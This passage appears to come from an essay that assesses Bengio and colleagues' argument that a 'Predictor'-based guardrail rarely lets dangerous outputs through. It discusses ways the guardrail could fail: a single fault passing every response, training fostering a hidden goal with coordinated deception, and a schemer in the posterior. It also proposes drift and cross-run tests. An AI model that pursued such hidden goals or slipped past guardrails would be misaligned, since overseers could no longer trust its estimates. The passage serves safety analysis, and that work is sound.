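**One fault could cause every error.** The figure of 10^−20,000 assumes that the errors are independent. But the chatbot's guardrail compares the Predictor's estimates of the chance of harm if a response goes out and if it doesn't. A Predictor that always gives the same number for both will let every response through, as long as the guardrail tolerates some increase in risk, however small. That single fault could produce all 10,000 errors. If one random network in a million had it, the share of dangerous Predictors could be far larger than in the illustration.

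Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also require training to give safety questions a minimum weight, so such a broad fault should raise the loss and training should remove it. This reply is reasonable for a well-trained Predictor, but R is the largest share in any band, including high-loss bands, so the simple bound might be too weak to be useful. A refined version in their appendix treats each band separately, so a dangerous high-loss band matters only to the extent that training might leave the Predictor in it.

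**Training might favour the pattern.** A trained network is very different from a random one. To predict people well, it may have to learn how they plan and deceive, and it might reuse what it learned to pursue a goal of its own. A single compact goal could then produce thousands of coordinated errors.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either show up in the Predictor's written explanations or cause errors that the loss penalizes. Training could favor the goal only through an accidental link between danger and something that training does respond to, such as a good fit to the data. They expect the logarithm of C to grow at most in proportion to the number of coordinated errors.

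The final chance depends heavily on how fast C grows with the number of errors. In the chatbot example, suppose training doubled the share of dangerous Predictors for each of the 10,000 errors. C would be about 10^3,010, and the final chance would still be about 10^−16,990. But if training multiplied the share by 100 for each error, C would be 10^20,000, which would cancel the rarity. The argument in the appendix has a larger margin because it ties the rarity to the total number of possible questions, which is much larger than the number of errors. Even so, according to the appendix, the advantage can collapse if the dangerous errors barely affect the loss.

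**Real systems may not meet the conditions.** Developers might start from an existing language model, and the comparison with random networks would then not apply, because the model has already learned from human text and may have picked up human drives. Bengio and colleagues specify that the full design must not start this way, though they suggest doing so in experiments. On 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to an early, "scrappy" version, but thought such a version would probably be fine anyway.

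Selection by consequences could also return after training. If a company repeatedly keeps the Predictors whose deployment goes well for it and discards the others, it is choosing them partly for their effects. Bengio and colleagues forbid this and allow developers to choose between versions only by how well they perform on fixed data. The Predictor's answers wouldn't show whether a company had followed this rule, so an outsider would have to inspect the company's decisions.

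**The posterior might contain a malicious agent**, because the best explanation of the data might include a hidden schemer. The reply is that an honest Predictor can describe a schemer without acting like one, and its estimates of harm should rise if it believes the schemer exists. This seems convincing for the exact posterior, but a trained Predictor only approximates it, so the earlier objections still apply.

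### What the tests could add

Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. But even if the search never missed one, finding none among 1,000 randomly chosen Predictors would only show, at 95% confidence, that their true share is at most 0.3%. No feasible number of tests could confirm a share as small as 10^−20,000.

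Drift tests could help with this search because they don't require anyone to know the posterior or wait for harm to occur. The tester would ask the predictor for the chance of harm, supply reports that bear on it, and check whether the later estimates are too low on average. The decision to release the answer must stay the same throughout, because that decision can change the chance of harm.

The tester could also compare Predictors from independent training runs. If dangerous patterns arise only by accident, the runs have no common reason to drift toward the same goal. Suppose 18 of 20 runs underestimated harms that would serve a goal the tester had chosen in advance, but didn't underestimate matched harms that wouldn't serve it. Something in the data or the training would have to be pushing them that way. That would be a serious problem for the claim that C is small, even if none of the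 20 Predictors had crossed the limit for danger.

These checks would have to differ from the ones used in training. The proposed training already works by removing inconsistencies between the Predictor's answers, so passing those same checks would mostly confirm that training had worked.
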